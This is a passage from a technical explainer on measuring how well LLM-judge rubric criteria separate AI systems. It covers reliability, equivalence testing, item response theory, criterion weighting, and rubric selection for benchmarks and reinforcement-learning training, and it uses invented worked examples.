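| GPT-5.6 Luna | 23.3% | 13.8% | 9.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 10.9% | 7.4% | 3.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 22.4% | 12.1% | 10.3 |

The method changes some verdicts, but more than half of the apparent changes would have occurred anyway. The rest may not all come from the method either, because the separate and whole-rubric runs were eight days apart and the providers could have updated their models in between.

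Separate judging was not more accurate overall. On essays by people learning English, Luna and Gemini matched the human ratings about 6 percentage points more often when they saw the whole rubric. Without those essays, none of the three judges showed a clear difference in overall accuracy. The effect also varied by criterion. With the whole rubric, Luna's accuracy on the learners' essays rose from 13.2% to 30.6% for syntax but fell from 44.6% to 32.6% for cohesion. Seeing related criteria together may help a judge work out what each one excludes, even if it also encourages a halo effect.

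In the Arena-Hard Auto study, Feuer and colleagues had judges assess correctness, conciseness and style separately. The models' scores changed dramatically, but their order stayed largely the same. Scoring the criteria together is therefore unlikely to be the only reason they agree. The order could be stable because the models differ in general quality or because the judges form the same impression each time.

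Separate calls are most useful for diagnosis, such as when developers need to know whether a system is weaker on depth than on coherence. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, they required 4.9 times as many requests but cost only about 1.8 times as much for Luna and Gemini. An evaluator can try both methods on a sample of reports before paying for separate calls throughout, but should also rerun one method unchanged to avoid mistaking the judge's ordinary inconsistency for an effect of the method.

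## How can separation be measured?

To tell whether the gaps between systems exceed the noise, an evaluator needs each system's average score, the number of reports behind it, and how much those scores vary among that system's reports.

### Variance between and within systems

Suppose four systems each write 50 reports, all on different tasks, and a judge scores them from 0 to 10 on two criteria. The table below gives invented averages. The last column is the standard deviation, which is roughly how far a single report's score tends to fall from its system's average and is the same for all four systems.

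| Criterion | System 1 | System 2 | System 3 | System 4 | Standard deviation within each system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9.0 | 9.1 | 9.0 | 9.1 | 0.6 |
| B | 6.2 | 6.9 | 7.4 | 8.0 | 1.2 |

The *variance* of the four averages measures how far apart they are. It is the sum of their squared distances from the overall average, divided by three (one less than the number of systems). This gives 0.0033 for A and 0.5825 for B.

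Some of this variance is noise. If a system's scores have a standard deviation of *s*, the average of *n* independent reports has a noise variance of *s*² / *n*, which is 0.0072 for A and 0.0288 for B. Subtracting the noise gives an estimate of how much the systems really differ:

between-system variance = variance of the averages − *s*² / *n*

For A, the result is −0.0039. A true variance can't be negative, so the estimate is zero. Four equally good systems would usually have averages further apart than these. For B, the result is about 0.55.

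*Reliability* is the share of the variance in the averages that comes from real differences between the systems. When each average covers 50 reports, reliability is 0.55 / 0.58, or about 0.95, for B and zero for A. B's reliability would be 0.28 with one report per system and 0.81 with 11.

Estimates from four systems are rough. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for B's reliability runs from about 0.84 to above 0.99. For A, the data don't rule out a true standard deviation between systems of up to about 0.15 points.

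The variation in scores within a system comes partly from the judge's inconsistency, which can be large. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small OpenAI models scored the same responses 50 times. Inconsistency accounted for 44.7% of the variance in scores and had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, so a single score could easily be off by a point. Averaging several scores for each report would reduce this noise, but reducing the effect of variation in the system's own work requires more reports.

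When several judges score the same work, reliability also depends on whether differences in their harshness matter. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) calculates both consistency, which ignores these differences, and absolute agreement, which counts them. If one judge always gives a point less than another, they still rank the systems identically, so consistency is enough for a ranking. A criterion with a pass mark needs absolute agreement, because the harsher judge would fail more reports.

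### Why "no significant difference" does not mean equal

The largest gap on criterion A is 0.1 points. Its standard error, which measures how much the gap would vary if the systems wrote new reports, is the square root of 0.0072 + 0.0072, or 0.12. By convention, a gap is statistically significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, or 0.24 points here. The gap is therefore not significant, but a real difference could easily have produced the same result.

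The *power* of a test is its chance of detecting a real gap of a given size. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) uses 2.8 standard errors as the smallest effect that a study has an 80% chance of detecting. On criterion A, this is 0.34 points. The test would miss a true gap of 0.24 about half the time and one of 0.1 about 87% of the time. Detecting a gap of 0.1 with 80% power would take about 565 reports per system.

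Zhang and colleagues reported only that some criteria showed no significant difference, but T2R-bench was probably large enough to support a stronger claim. If coherence scores had a standard deviation of 0.6 and the 910 reports from each model were independent, the standard error of the difference between two models' mean scores would be about 0.03 points. The comparison could then have shown that the means differed by less than a tenth of a point.

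### Testing for equivalence

An *equivalence test* assumes that two systems differ by a meaningful amount unless the data show otherwise. The evaluator first chooses a margin, the smallest difference that would matter in practice. The systems count as equivalent only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the gap between them lies between minus and plus that margin. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (Knopov and Shvai, 2026) explains that this is the same as running two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one for each direction.

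For a gap of 0.1 on criterion A, the interval is 0.1 ± 1.645 × 0.12, or about −0.10 to 0.30. This falls just within a margin of 0.3, so the two systems are equivalent by that standard. With a margin of 0.25, the result is inconclusive because the test shows neither a difference nor equivalence.

Two systems can also differ slightly and still count as equivalent. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) compared listeners' ratings of two systems on a five-point scale, with an equivalence margin of 0.25. The 90% interval for the difference ran from 0.002 to 0.229. It excludes zero, which suggests a real difference, but it stays within the margin, so the difference is too small to matter by that standard.

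The evaluator has to set the equivalence margin before seeing the results. Choosing a margin of 0.30 because the interval ends just below it would guarantee a pass. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* reports margins calculated from its data, but uses them only to record which effects the data rule out, not to prove equivalence.

There is no standard margin. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) uses 5 percentage points because the gap to the next tier of models was 30 to 48 points. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) uses 3 points on a 100-point scale, about 0.2 standard deviations and less than the usual disagreement between human raters. On criterion A, 0.2 standard deviations would be 0.12 points, much stricter than either margin.

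Showing that two systems are equivalent within a strict margin takes many reports. With 50 reports per system and a margin of 0.25, two systems that were truly equal on criterion A would pass an equivalence test only about a third of the time. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 100 reports per system, or about 430 with a margin of 0.12. Knopov and Shvai describe a test in which one of them compared two training methods, using two runs of each, and couldn't show that the methods were equivalent. They later calculated that the test had about a 3% chance of succeeding and that it needed 12 runs per method.

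### When systems share tasks

Most report benchmarks give every system the same tasks. A hard task then tends to lower every system's score, which leaves the gaps between them unchanged. The evaluator can remove this source of noise by calculating the difference between two systems on each task and then averaging the differences. If the two systems' scores correlate at *r* across tasks, the standard error of the gap is

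*s* × √(2(1 − *r*) / *n*)

With a correlation of 0.5, the standard error on criterion A falls from 0.12 to 0.085. The 90% interval for a gap of 0.1 narrows to [−0.04, 0.24], so the same two averages now pass with a margin of 0.25. If every pair of systems correlates at 0.5, the noise to subtract in the variance calculation also halves. B's reliability then rises to about 0.98, while A's estimated between-system variance stays at zero.

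Readers can't work out these standard errors from averages alone. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) therefore recommends publishing the difference between each pair of models, its standard error and the correlation between their scores.

Knopov and Shvai's analysis implies that if the shared tasks happen to suit one system, running both systems on them again will not reveal this. In Anand's model of the noise, only adding judges can reduce the effect of one judge's preference for particular systems.

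Published standard errors may leave out some of this noise. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Messing, which found that standard errors in typical evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. If the standard error of 0.12 for criterion A were half the true value, the 90% interval would run from −0.29 to 0.49, and the systems would no longer pass even with a margin of 0.3.

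### Counting the pairs a criterion separates

The share of system pairs that a criterion separates is easier to explain than a variance. Researchers who evaluate search engines call this share *discriminative power*. *On Penalising Late Arrival of Relevant Documents in Information Retrieval Evaluation* (Sakai, 2007) uses it to compare measures of search quality on 15 systems, which form 105 pairs. Sakai tested each pair for a significant difference by *bootstrapping*, which meant drawing 1,000 new samples from the original search topics. *Evaluating Information Retrieval Metrics Based on Bootstrap Hypothesis Tests* (Sakai, 2007) also uses these tests to estimate how large the gap between two systems' scores must be to reach a given level of confidence.

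*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar measure, called *separability*, for the benchmark Arena-Hard Auto. It counts a pair as separated if the 95% confidence intervals of the two scores don't overlap. The choice of rule can change the result, as the table below shows for criterion B.

| Rule for separating a pair | Smallest gap that counts | Pairs separated on B |
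|---|---|---|
| Significant when tested alone | 0.47 | 6 of 6 |
| Significant in Tukey's test of all pairs together | 0.62 | 4 of 6 |
| 95% intervals don't overlap | 0.67 | 4 of 6 |

No rule separates any pair of systems on criterion A. On criterion B, the stricter rules do not separate systems 2 and 3, which are 0.5 points apart, or systems 3 and 4, which are 0.6 points apart.

Testing each pair alone produces more false alarms as the number of systems grows. If 20 systems were equally good, about 9 or 10 of their 190 pairs would differ significantly by chance at the 5% level. A software page from the Japanese search-evaluation project NTCIR (2016) therefore calls it more appropriate to test all pairs together with a version of Tukey's test, as *Meta-evaluation of Conversational Search Evaluation Metrics* (2021) does. Checking for overlap is also strict, but it isn't a formal test of the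 difference, and *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) warns that it can miss small but significant differences.

Among 20 leading models, Arena-Hard Auto separated 87.4% of pairs and MT-Bench separated 22.6%. Some of this advantage comes from size, since Arena-Hard Auto has 500 prompts and MT-Bench has 160. Li and colleagues also made a fairer comparison between two sets of 250 prompts from the same collection of real conversations. The set chosen for difficulty and quality separated 86.7% of pairs, and a random set separated 75.6%.

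A benchmark can separate many pairs and still rank them in the wrong order. Li and colleagues gave each pair a score of 1 if the benchmark and human votes both separated it and agreed on the order, −1 if both separated it but disagreed on the order, and 0 if either failed to separate it. The average was 0.89 for the chosen prompts and 0.36 for the random ones.

The share of separated pairs also depends heavily on which systems are included. *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of knowledge of Australian clinical policy, separated 155 of the 378 pairs formed by 28 models. It separated none of the pairs among the five best models served through their developers' interfaces, although their scores ranged from 82.2% to 92.7%. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), a test of coding agents, separated 26 of 45 pairs, including seven of the ten pairs among its top five. Correcting for the number of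 pairs tested would leave 17 of the 26 separated.

### The saturation index

Akhtar and colleagues measure saturation by comparing only the best system with the fifth-best. They divide the gap between the two scores by its standard error to get *R*, and then calculate

saturation index = *e*^(−*R*²)

The index is 1 if the two scores are identical and approaches 0 as the difference between them grows. Akhtar and colleagues call values of at least 0.7 high and values of at least 0.9 very high.

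Akhtar and colleagues deliberately use a larger standard error than usual. They calculate it as if a benchmark with *n* test items had only √*n*, so that the largest benchmarks don't get a low index just because of their size. If the best model scores 90% and the fifth-best 85% on 400 items, treating the 400 items as 20 gives an index of 0.79, which is high. Using all 400 gives 0.01, and the gap would be statistically significant. When they switched from √*n* to *n*, the order of their 60 benchmarks stayed similar, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but only 18.3% kept the same label.

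The larger standard error also allows the index to reach high values. By a rough calculation, the highest and fifth-highest scores among five equally good systems with independent noise would typically differ by about 1.6 ordinary standard errors, giving an index of about 0.08, which Akhtar and colleagues label low. For criterion A in the example, comparing the best and worst of the four systems gives 0.50, a moderate value, even though the estimated between-system variance is zero. Akhtar and colleagues say that scores from judges need their own error estimates, so evaluators of reports should not apply these labels directly.

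In one study, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had a high or very high saturation index. Age and a small number of test items were the most consistent predictors of saturation. The link with the number of items comes partly from the index's formula, because more items mean a smaller standard error. Keeping the test data private made no clear difference, though only four of the benchmarks had private test data.

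### Item response theory

*Item response theory*, which comes from educational testing, suits checklists of yes-or-no criteria. It estimates the quality of each system together with the difficulty and discrimination of each criterion. In the common two-parameter version, the chance that a system passes is

*P* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

Here *θ* is the system's quality and *b* is the criterion's difficulty, the quality at which a system has a 50% chance of passing. The discrimination, *a*, describes how steeply the chance of passing rises around that point. The table below applies the formula to two systems with qualities of −0.5 and 0.5.

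| Criterion | *a* | *b* | Weaker system passes | Stronger system passes | Information at *θ* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp, medium difficulty | 2 | 0 | 27% | 73% | 1.00 |
| Blunt, medium difficulty | 0.5 | 0 | 44% | 56% | 0.06 |
| Sharp but very easy | 2 | −3 | 99.3% | 99.9% | 0.01 |

The very easy criterion has high discrimination, but it barely separates these two systems because both nearly always pass it. It would separate much weaker systems well. *Item information*, *a*²*P*(1 − *P*), measures how much a criterion helps to estimate quality at a particular level, so it is a better guide than *a* alone to which criteria separate the systems being compared.

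*CalibratedRubric* (Chen, Sun et al., 2026) uses item information to shorten checklists. It first removes criteria on which model judges often disagree, then repeatedly adds the remaining criterion that provides the most new information across the estimated range of quality. On financial decision-support tasks, this method needed 49 criteria to produce a ranking of 15 systems that correlated at 0.95 with a reference ranking, while random selection needed 131. On tasks that involved reasoning from evidence, it needed 28 criteria and random selection needed 51. The reference ranking used criteria that were not available for selection, but it covered the same systems.

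The criteria may not have differed much in discrimination. A simpler model, in which every criterion has the same discrimination, did better on two standard statistical checks in five of the six data sets, and the checks gave conflicting results for the sixth. Chen and colleagues attribute the savings to choosing suitable difficulties and covering the range of quality. Most of the data sets had only six to 15 systems, which provided little information for estimating a separate discrimination for each criterion. The gap in pass rates between stronger and weaker models is a simpler measure that doesn't need this kind of statistical model.

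Report criteria can also break the theory's assumptions. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) assumes that better work is more likely to pass every criterion, and that verdicts are independent of one another for work of a given quality. The first assumption fails if a concise report is better overall but less likely to pass a criterion that rewards detail. A halo effect, where a grader's overall impression of a report influences each verdict, would break the independence assumption.

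Evaluators can use residual correlations, as Sunkavalli did for essays, to check whether criteria remain correlated after accounting for estimated quality. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) applied the theory to search results. On one collection, the average correlation between criteria fell from 0.60 to 0.12 after accounting for each document's estimated quality, below the usual warning level of 0.2. However, the quality estimate may absorb part of a halo effect. The paper also warns that a rubric can pass every check and still miss part of what makes a result relevant.

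### Range restriction

Reliability falls when the systems are more alike, even if the judge is just as accurate. This effect is called *range restriction*. In the worked example, B's reliability is 0.95 because the systems' true quality has an estimated standard deviation of 0.74 points. With the same noise, reliability would fall to 0.58 if the standard deviation were 0.2 points, and to 0.26 if it were 0.1 points.

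*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows the effect with individual answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 180 short science answers against ten-item checklists. KR-20, a standard reliability measure for yes-or-no items, was 0.5223 for the model's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct ones, so a perfect judge would have looked no more reliable by this measure. In simulations, Zhu kept the judge's error rate at 4.72% and changed only how much the answers varied in quality. KR-20 rose from 0.01 when all the answers had the same underlying quality to 0.68 when quality varied most.

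A judge can miss a fixed reliability standard because the samples it scores vary too little. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) treats reliability above 0.7 as acceptable for a judge, but Zhu objects that this kind of reliability also depends on the samples. If a benchmark dropped its weakest systems, for example, reliability could fall without any change in the judge. Publishing the standard error and the spread of the systems' scores alongside reliability would let readers see why it fell.

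A judge's errors can raise KR-20. In Zhu's data, the errors tended to cluster in the same answers, which makes a checklist look more internally consistent. If the errors had occurred independently at the same rates, KR-20 would have averaged 0.47 instead of 0.52. Comparing a judge's verdicts with the correct ones is a better way to assess the judge. Haiku wrongly accepted 10.4% of the points that were missing from an answer but wrongly rejected 0.1% of those that were present.

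### Numerical scores, checklists and votes

For numerical scores, the variance calculation and equivalence tests usually work best because they use the size of each difference. However, they treat a rise from 8 to 9 as equal to a rise from 3 to 4, which may not match how the judge uses the scale. They also can't recover differences hidden by a ceiling effect.

For yes-or-no items, the noise depends on the pass rate. With 50 independent reports per system, two pass rates near 50% must differ by about 28 percentage points for an 80% chance of detection. Near 95%, a gap of about 12 points is enough, but a system at 95% can be beaten by at most 5 points. When two systems are tested on the same tasks, McNemar's test has more power because it uses only the tasks on which one system passes and the other fails. Item response theory is useful when there are many items and enough systems to estimate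 each item's properties.

Equal pass rates can hide differences on individual tasks. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) examined 1,707 comparisons between language models and their compressed versions. In 145 comparisons, the two had the same accuracy, but in 128 of those they got different items right. Singh also calculated that pairing the results item by item would typically cut the number of items needed to show equivalence to about a quarter. The calculated item counts are too low for the 80% power Singh states, because the formula accounts for the interval exceeding the margin on only one side. If two models are truly equal, the actual power is about 60%, and reaching 80% would take about 1.4 times as many items.

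For pairwise votes, evaluators often use the *Bradley–Terry model*, as Li and colleagues do for Arena-Hard Auto. It gives each system a strength *β*, and the chance that system *i* beats system *j* is

*P* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−(*β*ᵢ − *β*ⱼ)))

Bootstrapping the votes gives confidence intervals for the strengths or win rates, which the evaluator can use to count separated pairs.

A vote records which report won but not by how much. In the worked example, if scores were normally distributed and a judge always chose the higher-scoring report, the best system would beat the worst about 55% of the time on criterion A and 86% on B. Showing that the win rate on A was above 50% would take roughly 900 comparisons, while detecting the difference from scores would take about 565 reports per system. Votes are a better choice when the judge notices differences side by side that it misses when scoring reports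 separately, as Wu and colleagues found for readability. But summarizing votes as a single strength for each system can't represent a cycle in which system 1 usually beats system 2, system 2 beats system 3, and system 3 beats system 1.

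## How should criteria be chosen and weighted?

A criterion that separates systems isn't necessarily worth scoring. The number of headings in a report, for example, might differ between systems by far more than noise and still have nothing to do with quality. Evaluators therefore need to ask both whether a criterion matters to the people who will use the reports and whether the systems differ on it.

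The British manual *Multi-criteria analysis*, a guide to decisions with several objectives, describes two ways to find criteria. An analyst can work from the bottom up, by asking how the options differ in ways that matter, or from the top down, by asking what the decision should achieve. The bottom-up method can miss a fault that every option shares. For example, if every system gives impractical advice, only an analyst who starts from what readers need is likely to think of scoring practicality.

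| | The systems differ | The systems score alike |
|---|---|---|
| **It matters to readers** | Use it in the ranking | Check that the judge can detect faults, then keep it as a minimum or for diagnosis |
| **It doesn't matter to readers** | Leave it out, however widely the scores vary | Drop it |

Completeness is usually important and separates reports well. Grammar is also important, but it usually doesn't separate the leading systems. Decorative formatting often separates reports but isn't important, though it may be to a consultancy that sends its reports straight to clients. Unimportant criteria that separate reports cause the most trouble, because a method based only on scores can't distinguish them from important ones that do the same.

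### How much an important criterion should weigh

*Swing weighting*, a technique from decision analysis, bases a criterion's weight on the *swing*, which is the gap between the best and worst option, and on how much that gap matters. The UK government guidance *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024) explains it with the purchase of a family car. Safety is very important to most buyers, but if all the cars under review are about equally safe, its weight should be low because it hardly helps to choose between them. Parnell and Trainor (2009) observe that many analysts consider only importance when they set weights.

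In swing weighting, participants score the worst option on each criterion 0 and the best 100. They give a weight of 100 to the criterion whose swing from worst to best matters most. They then weight the other criteria by comparing their swings with that one, so a swing that matters half as much gets 50.

Without this step, a very small difference in scores can decide which system is chosen. In an invented example, system A scores 9.6 for language and 6.0 for completeness, and system B scores 9.5 and 8.0. After rescaling, A has 100 for language and 0 for completeness, and B has the reverse. An evaluator who considers language more important and gives it 60% of the weight would choose A by 60 to 40, although A's lead in language is only 0.1 points. If the evaluator instead values one point of language as much as 1.5 points of completeness, the language difference is worth 0.15 and the completeness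 difference 2.0. The weights become 7% and 93%, and B wins by 93 to 7.

T2R-bench averages the judge's scores without stretching them in this way, so a narrow gap already has little effect. With weights of 60% and 40% on the original scores, A gains 0.06 points from language and B gains 0.80 from completeness. Cutting the weight of language as well would reduce its effect a second time for the same narrow gap. If there is no gap, the criterion can't change the order at any weight.

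Swing weights need updating whenever the systems change. Suppose system C joins the comparison with 5.0 for language and 7.0 for completeness. Language scores now run from 5.0 to 9.6, so the weight of language should rise from 7% to about 78%. A beats C by 78 to 11 with the new weights, but would lose by 47 to 7 with the old ones, even though C has bad grammar.

People can disagree even about carefully chosen weights, and the disagreement can change which option ranks first. In an example from the UK guidance, one option leads another by 85 to 78.5. Raising the weight of one criterion from 50% to 60%, and lowering two others by 5 percentage points each, puts the second option ahead by 83 to 82.5. Readers can test other weights on a benchmark only if it publishes a score for each criterion.

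### Weights from the scores alone

Some methods avoid arguments about importance by calculating the weights from the scores. pymcdm's *Objective weights*, a page of documentation for a software library, includes one that uses Shannon's entropy. For *m* systems, let *p*ᵢⱼ be system *i*'s share of the total score on criterion *j*. The entropy of the criterion and its weight are

*E*ⱼ = −(1 / ln *m*) × Σᵢ *p*ᵢⱼ ln *p*ᵢⱼ

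*w*ⱼ = (1 − *E*ⱼ) / Σₖ (1 − *E*ₖ)

If all the systems score the same, *E* is 1 and the criterion gets no weight. The more unequal the scores, the higher the weight.

If three systems score 6, 7 and 8 for completeness, and 2, 4 and 9 for decorative formatting, entropy weighting gives formatting 96% of the weight and completeness 4%. The formula doesn't account for what readers want, so a criterion that rewarded length alone would get the same 96% if its scores were 2, 4 and 9.

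The weights also depend on how generous the judge is. A criterion with scores of 1, 2 and 3 gets about 17 times the weight of one with scores of 7, 8 and 9, although the gaps between the systems are identical. A stricter judge could therefore change the weights without seeing larger differences between the reports.

CRITIC, short for Criteria Importance Through Intercriteria Correlation, also considers overlap. As KÜRE Ansiklopedi's *CRITIC Method* explains, it combines the variation within each criterion with the relationships between criteria. The weight is proportional to

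*σ*ⱼ × Σₖ (1 − *r*ⱼₖ)

where *σ*ⱼ is the standard deviation of the rescaled scores and *r*ⱼₖ is the correlation between criteria *j* and *k*. This reduces the weight of criteria that largely repeat one another, which is useful when a judge's scores overlap. But it also rewards a criterion for having nothing to do with the others. If completeness and depth correlate at 0.9, formatting correlates with neither, and all three have the same spread, formatting gets 48% of the weight and the other two get 26% each. A judge that scored a criterion at random would produce the same kind of bonus.

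Mukhametzyanov (2021), in *Specific Character of Objective Methods for Determining Weights of Criteria*, compared entropy, CRITIC and standard-deviation weights and concluded that using them is sometimes incorrect. These calculations can help an evaluator notice a criterion whose scores barely vary or one that duplicates another, but someone still has to decide whether the variation matters.

### Asking a model which criteria matter

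Language models can help with that decision. *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, October 2026) describes a method that uses only the task and the list of criteria, so it sets the weights before anyone sees a score. A model compares every pair of criteria in both orders and picks the one that is more important for the task. A preference counts only if it is the same in both orders. Ten criteria require 90 comparisons.

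The method enters the results in a matrix **A**. If the model prefers criterion *i* to criterion *j*, the entry *a*ᵢⱼ is a fixed ratio *α* greater than 1, and *a*ⱼᵢ is 1/*α*. If it prefers neither, both entries are 1. The weights ***w*** come from the equation

**A*****w*** = *λ****w***

where *λ* is the matrix's largest eigenvalue. When the comparisons fit together perfectly, a preferred criterion gets exactly *α* times the weight of the other. When they conflict too much, for example because the model prefers the first criterion to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first, it repeats the comparisons with its earlier reasons in view.

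One of the paper's examples compares two answers about the capital of France. One correctly names Paris, and the other names the wrong city but has a heading and a friendly closing. If correctness, heading and closing have equal weights, the wrong answer scores two thirds and the right answer one third. If *α* is 3 and the model ranks correctness above both of the others, the weights are 60%, 20% and 20%, and the right answer wins.

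The method outperformed equal weights and several rival methods on six collections of paired answers with known preferences. But with any fixed ratio of weights, enough minor criteria can together outweigh correctness. If the Paris example had four minor criteria instead of two, correctness would have a weight of 3/7, and a wrong answer that satisfied all four would win with 4/7. If a report with invented figures is unacceptable however well it reads, accuracy needs a minimum standard as well as a large weight.

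These weights don't need reducing when systems score alike, because equal pass rates leave the ranking unchanged at any weight.

### Asking a model which criteria will separate

Models seem much less able to predict separation. *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 42 language models on 793 Cambridge reading questions. Trials with students had already measured each question's discrimination, which is the correlation between answering the question correctly and the total score.

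The models read each question with its correct answer and predicted its discrimination. Each model was run with four prompts, giving 168 sets of predictions. Within exams of the same level, the median correlation between the predicted and true rankings was 0.012, and the best was 0.172. Showing some models examples with known values taught them the usual range but did not reliably improve their rankings within a level.

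Having the models answer the exam questions worked better. Chen and colleagues treated each combination of model and prompt as a student and calculated how strongly success on each question correlated with success on the others. The resulting values had a correlation of 0.231 with those from human students, which is still too weak to replace a trial with students. The useful information came mainly from differences between the models, and telling a model to answer like a weak or strong student added little.

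These results don't transfer directly to reports. Models that take an exam stand in for students, but in a report benchmark the systems being compared can write the trial reports themselves. A trial run should therefore be more informative about report criteria than the figure of 0.231 would lead us to expect. Predictions might be better too, since guessing that analysis will separate systems more than spelling is probably easier than ranking similar reading questions. Even so, an evaluator who can do a trial run has little reason to rely on a prediction.

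### How Rubricon builds a rubric

*Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026), released in October, is an automatic method that uses trial answers in this way. For each task, it collects five answers from a stronger model and three from a weaker one. In the main experiments, the stronger model was GPT-5.1 and the weaker one was Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024.

A language model then drafts five rubrics, each a list of yes-or-no criteria with weights of 5, 3 or 1. A separate judge checks every answer against every criterion three times. For each criterion *c*, Rubricon calculates the gap in pass rates:

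*e*(*c*) = pass rate of the stronger model − pass rate of the weaker model

The table below applies the formula to three invented criteria for a sales report.

| Criterion | Stronger model | Weaker model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains why sales fell | 12 of 15 | 3 of 9 | +0.47 |
| States the period of the data | 15 of 15 | 9 of 9 | 0 |
| Keeps every paragraph under 50 words | 6 of 15 | 6 of 9 | −0.27 |

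Rubricon keeps the draft rubric with the largest average gap and looks for missing requirements in four steps. It first takes useful criteria from the other drafts, ignoring any that every answer passed in every check. It then compares the rubric with each explicit request in the task. Next, it writes deliberately bad answers whose faults the rubric might miss, has a reviewer who can't see the rubric find the faults, and turns them into criteria. Finally, it writes an answer meant to satisfy the whole rubric and has a reviewer look for anything important still missing.

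The last stage removes criteria with a gap below −0.10, along with those that a model rates as easy to satisfy with a weak or evasive answer. It would remove the rule about paragraph length in the table, but the criterion about the period of the data could stay because its gap is zero.

To test the rubrics, Tkachenko and colleagues used them to rank answers from eight other models and compared the rankings with those from expert-written rubrics. The average rank correlation across four benchmarks was 0.428, compared with 0.393 for the best rival method, which is the 9% improvement they report. The next table shows where the improvement came from.

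| Stage | Correlation with expert rubrics | Average number of criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Average draft | 0.359 | 20.6 |
| Draft with the largest gap | 0.364 | 20.6 |
| After the first two steps for missing requirements | 0.362 | 24.6 |
| After testing bad answers | 0.388 | 28.3 |
| After looking for omissions | 0.395 | 31.0 |
| After removing criteria | 0.408 | 26.7 |
| After a second round of additions and removals | 0.428 | 32.3 |

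Choosing the draft that best separated the two models added only 0.005, while looking for faults that the rubric had missed added far more. Merging all five drafts gave 0.402, but with about 103 criteria per task. The results support measuring separation as one part of building a rubric, but suggest that searching for missing requirements contributes more.

The gap is a guide to quality only if the stronger model's answers are better. Tkachenko and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't guaranteed for every answer, and choose two very unequal models to make exceptions unlikely. But a model can be better overall and still be worse on one criterion. In the emotional-support test by Huang and colleagues, for example, GPT-5 was worse than GPT-4.1 at knowing when not to give advice. If those two were the stronger and weaker models, Rubricon could remove a criterion for this quality because GPT-4.1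 scored higher on it. An evaluator should therefore read the criteria with negative gaps before deleting them.

Criteria chosen using very unequal models may not separate the leading systems. Anyone who wants to rank those systems also needs to check the criteria on answers from systems of similar quality.

### Why training needs criteria that separate

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to the same prompt, a judge scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. Many systems use a method called GRPO, which compares each answer with the rest of its group:

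advantage = (*r* − *μ*) / *σ*

Here *r* is the answer's score, *μ* is the group's average and *σ* is its standard deviation. Suppose four answers score 0, 1, 1 and 2 for depth and all score 2 for coherence. Their totals are 2, 3, 3 and 4, which differ from the average by −1, 0, 0 and +1, just as the depth scores alone would. Coherence therefore gives the model nothing to learn from, and if the answers tied on every criterion, the group would provide no signal.

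A saturated criterion adds about the same amount to every report's score, so it doesn't weaken the signal from the other criteria. But it uses judge requests and takes a place in the rubric that a more informative criterion could fill. Several training methods therefore replace or filter criteria as the model improves.

*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2026) trained a small open model to write research reports. Before training, a language model searches the web for each question and writes initial criteria, which stay in use throughout. During training, the language model compares the latest reports and proposes new criteria for strengths or faults that the existing ones miss, such as copying long passages from a source. The method discards proposed criteria on which all the reports score the same and keeps those whose scores have the largest standard deviations, up to a fixed number.

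Training without the new criteria lowered the average benchmark score by up to 2 points. In a shorter experiment without any new criteria, the average score was 56.7 with initial criteria written after a web search, 55.6 with initial criteria written without a search, and 54.8 with a general rubric.

*EvoRubric* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) adds two checks to the filter for spread. One model both answers the questions and writes the criteria. The first check uses a frozen copy of the original model to reject proposed criteria that are false, unsupported or redundant. The second rewards a set of criteria for ranking the answers similarly to other sets. The table below shows the results on two medical benchmarks when each check is removed.

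| Version | HealthBench | LLMEval-Med |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 45.13 | 53.75 |
| No reward for spread | 38.92 | 51.11 |
| No agreement between sets | 40.80 | 50.16 |
| No validity check | 43.13 | 47.81 |
| Model before training | 34.19 | 49.25 |

Removing the reward for spread lowered the HealthBench score most. But without the validity check, the model scored lower on LLMEval-Med than it had before training. Three annotators examined the final criteria for 20 medical questions and found 39% of the criteria invalid without the check, compared with 5% with it. The invalid criteria included unsupported demands about style and length, which are easy to find when a method searches for anything that varies.

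Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *SERPO*, combine spread and direction in a single formula:

usefulness = 4 × variance × agreement

The variance is calculated from a criterion's scores, which run from 0 to 1, and multiplying it by 4 makes its maximum 1. To calculate agreement, the method compares pairs of stored answers labelled good, normal or bad. It takes the share of pairs in which the better answer scores higher, subtracts the share in which the worse one does, and replaces a negative result with zero. A criterion that orders nine pairs out of ten correctly has an agreement of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. One that is right as often as it is wrong has an agreement of 0, so its usefulness is 0 however widely its scores vary.

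SERPO's weak point is that it uses the current rubric to label answers as good, normal or bad. If the first rubric happened to favour long answers, the "good" answers would be long, and a criterion that rewarded length would look useful. Labels from people who hadn't seen the rubric would avoid this circularity.

Criteria used in training also need a new check before they go into a benchmark. All the answers in a training group come from one model, so a wide spread in their scores doesn't show that the criterion separates different systems.

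### What happens when criteria saturate during training

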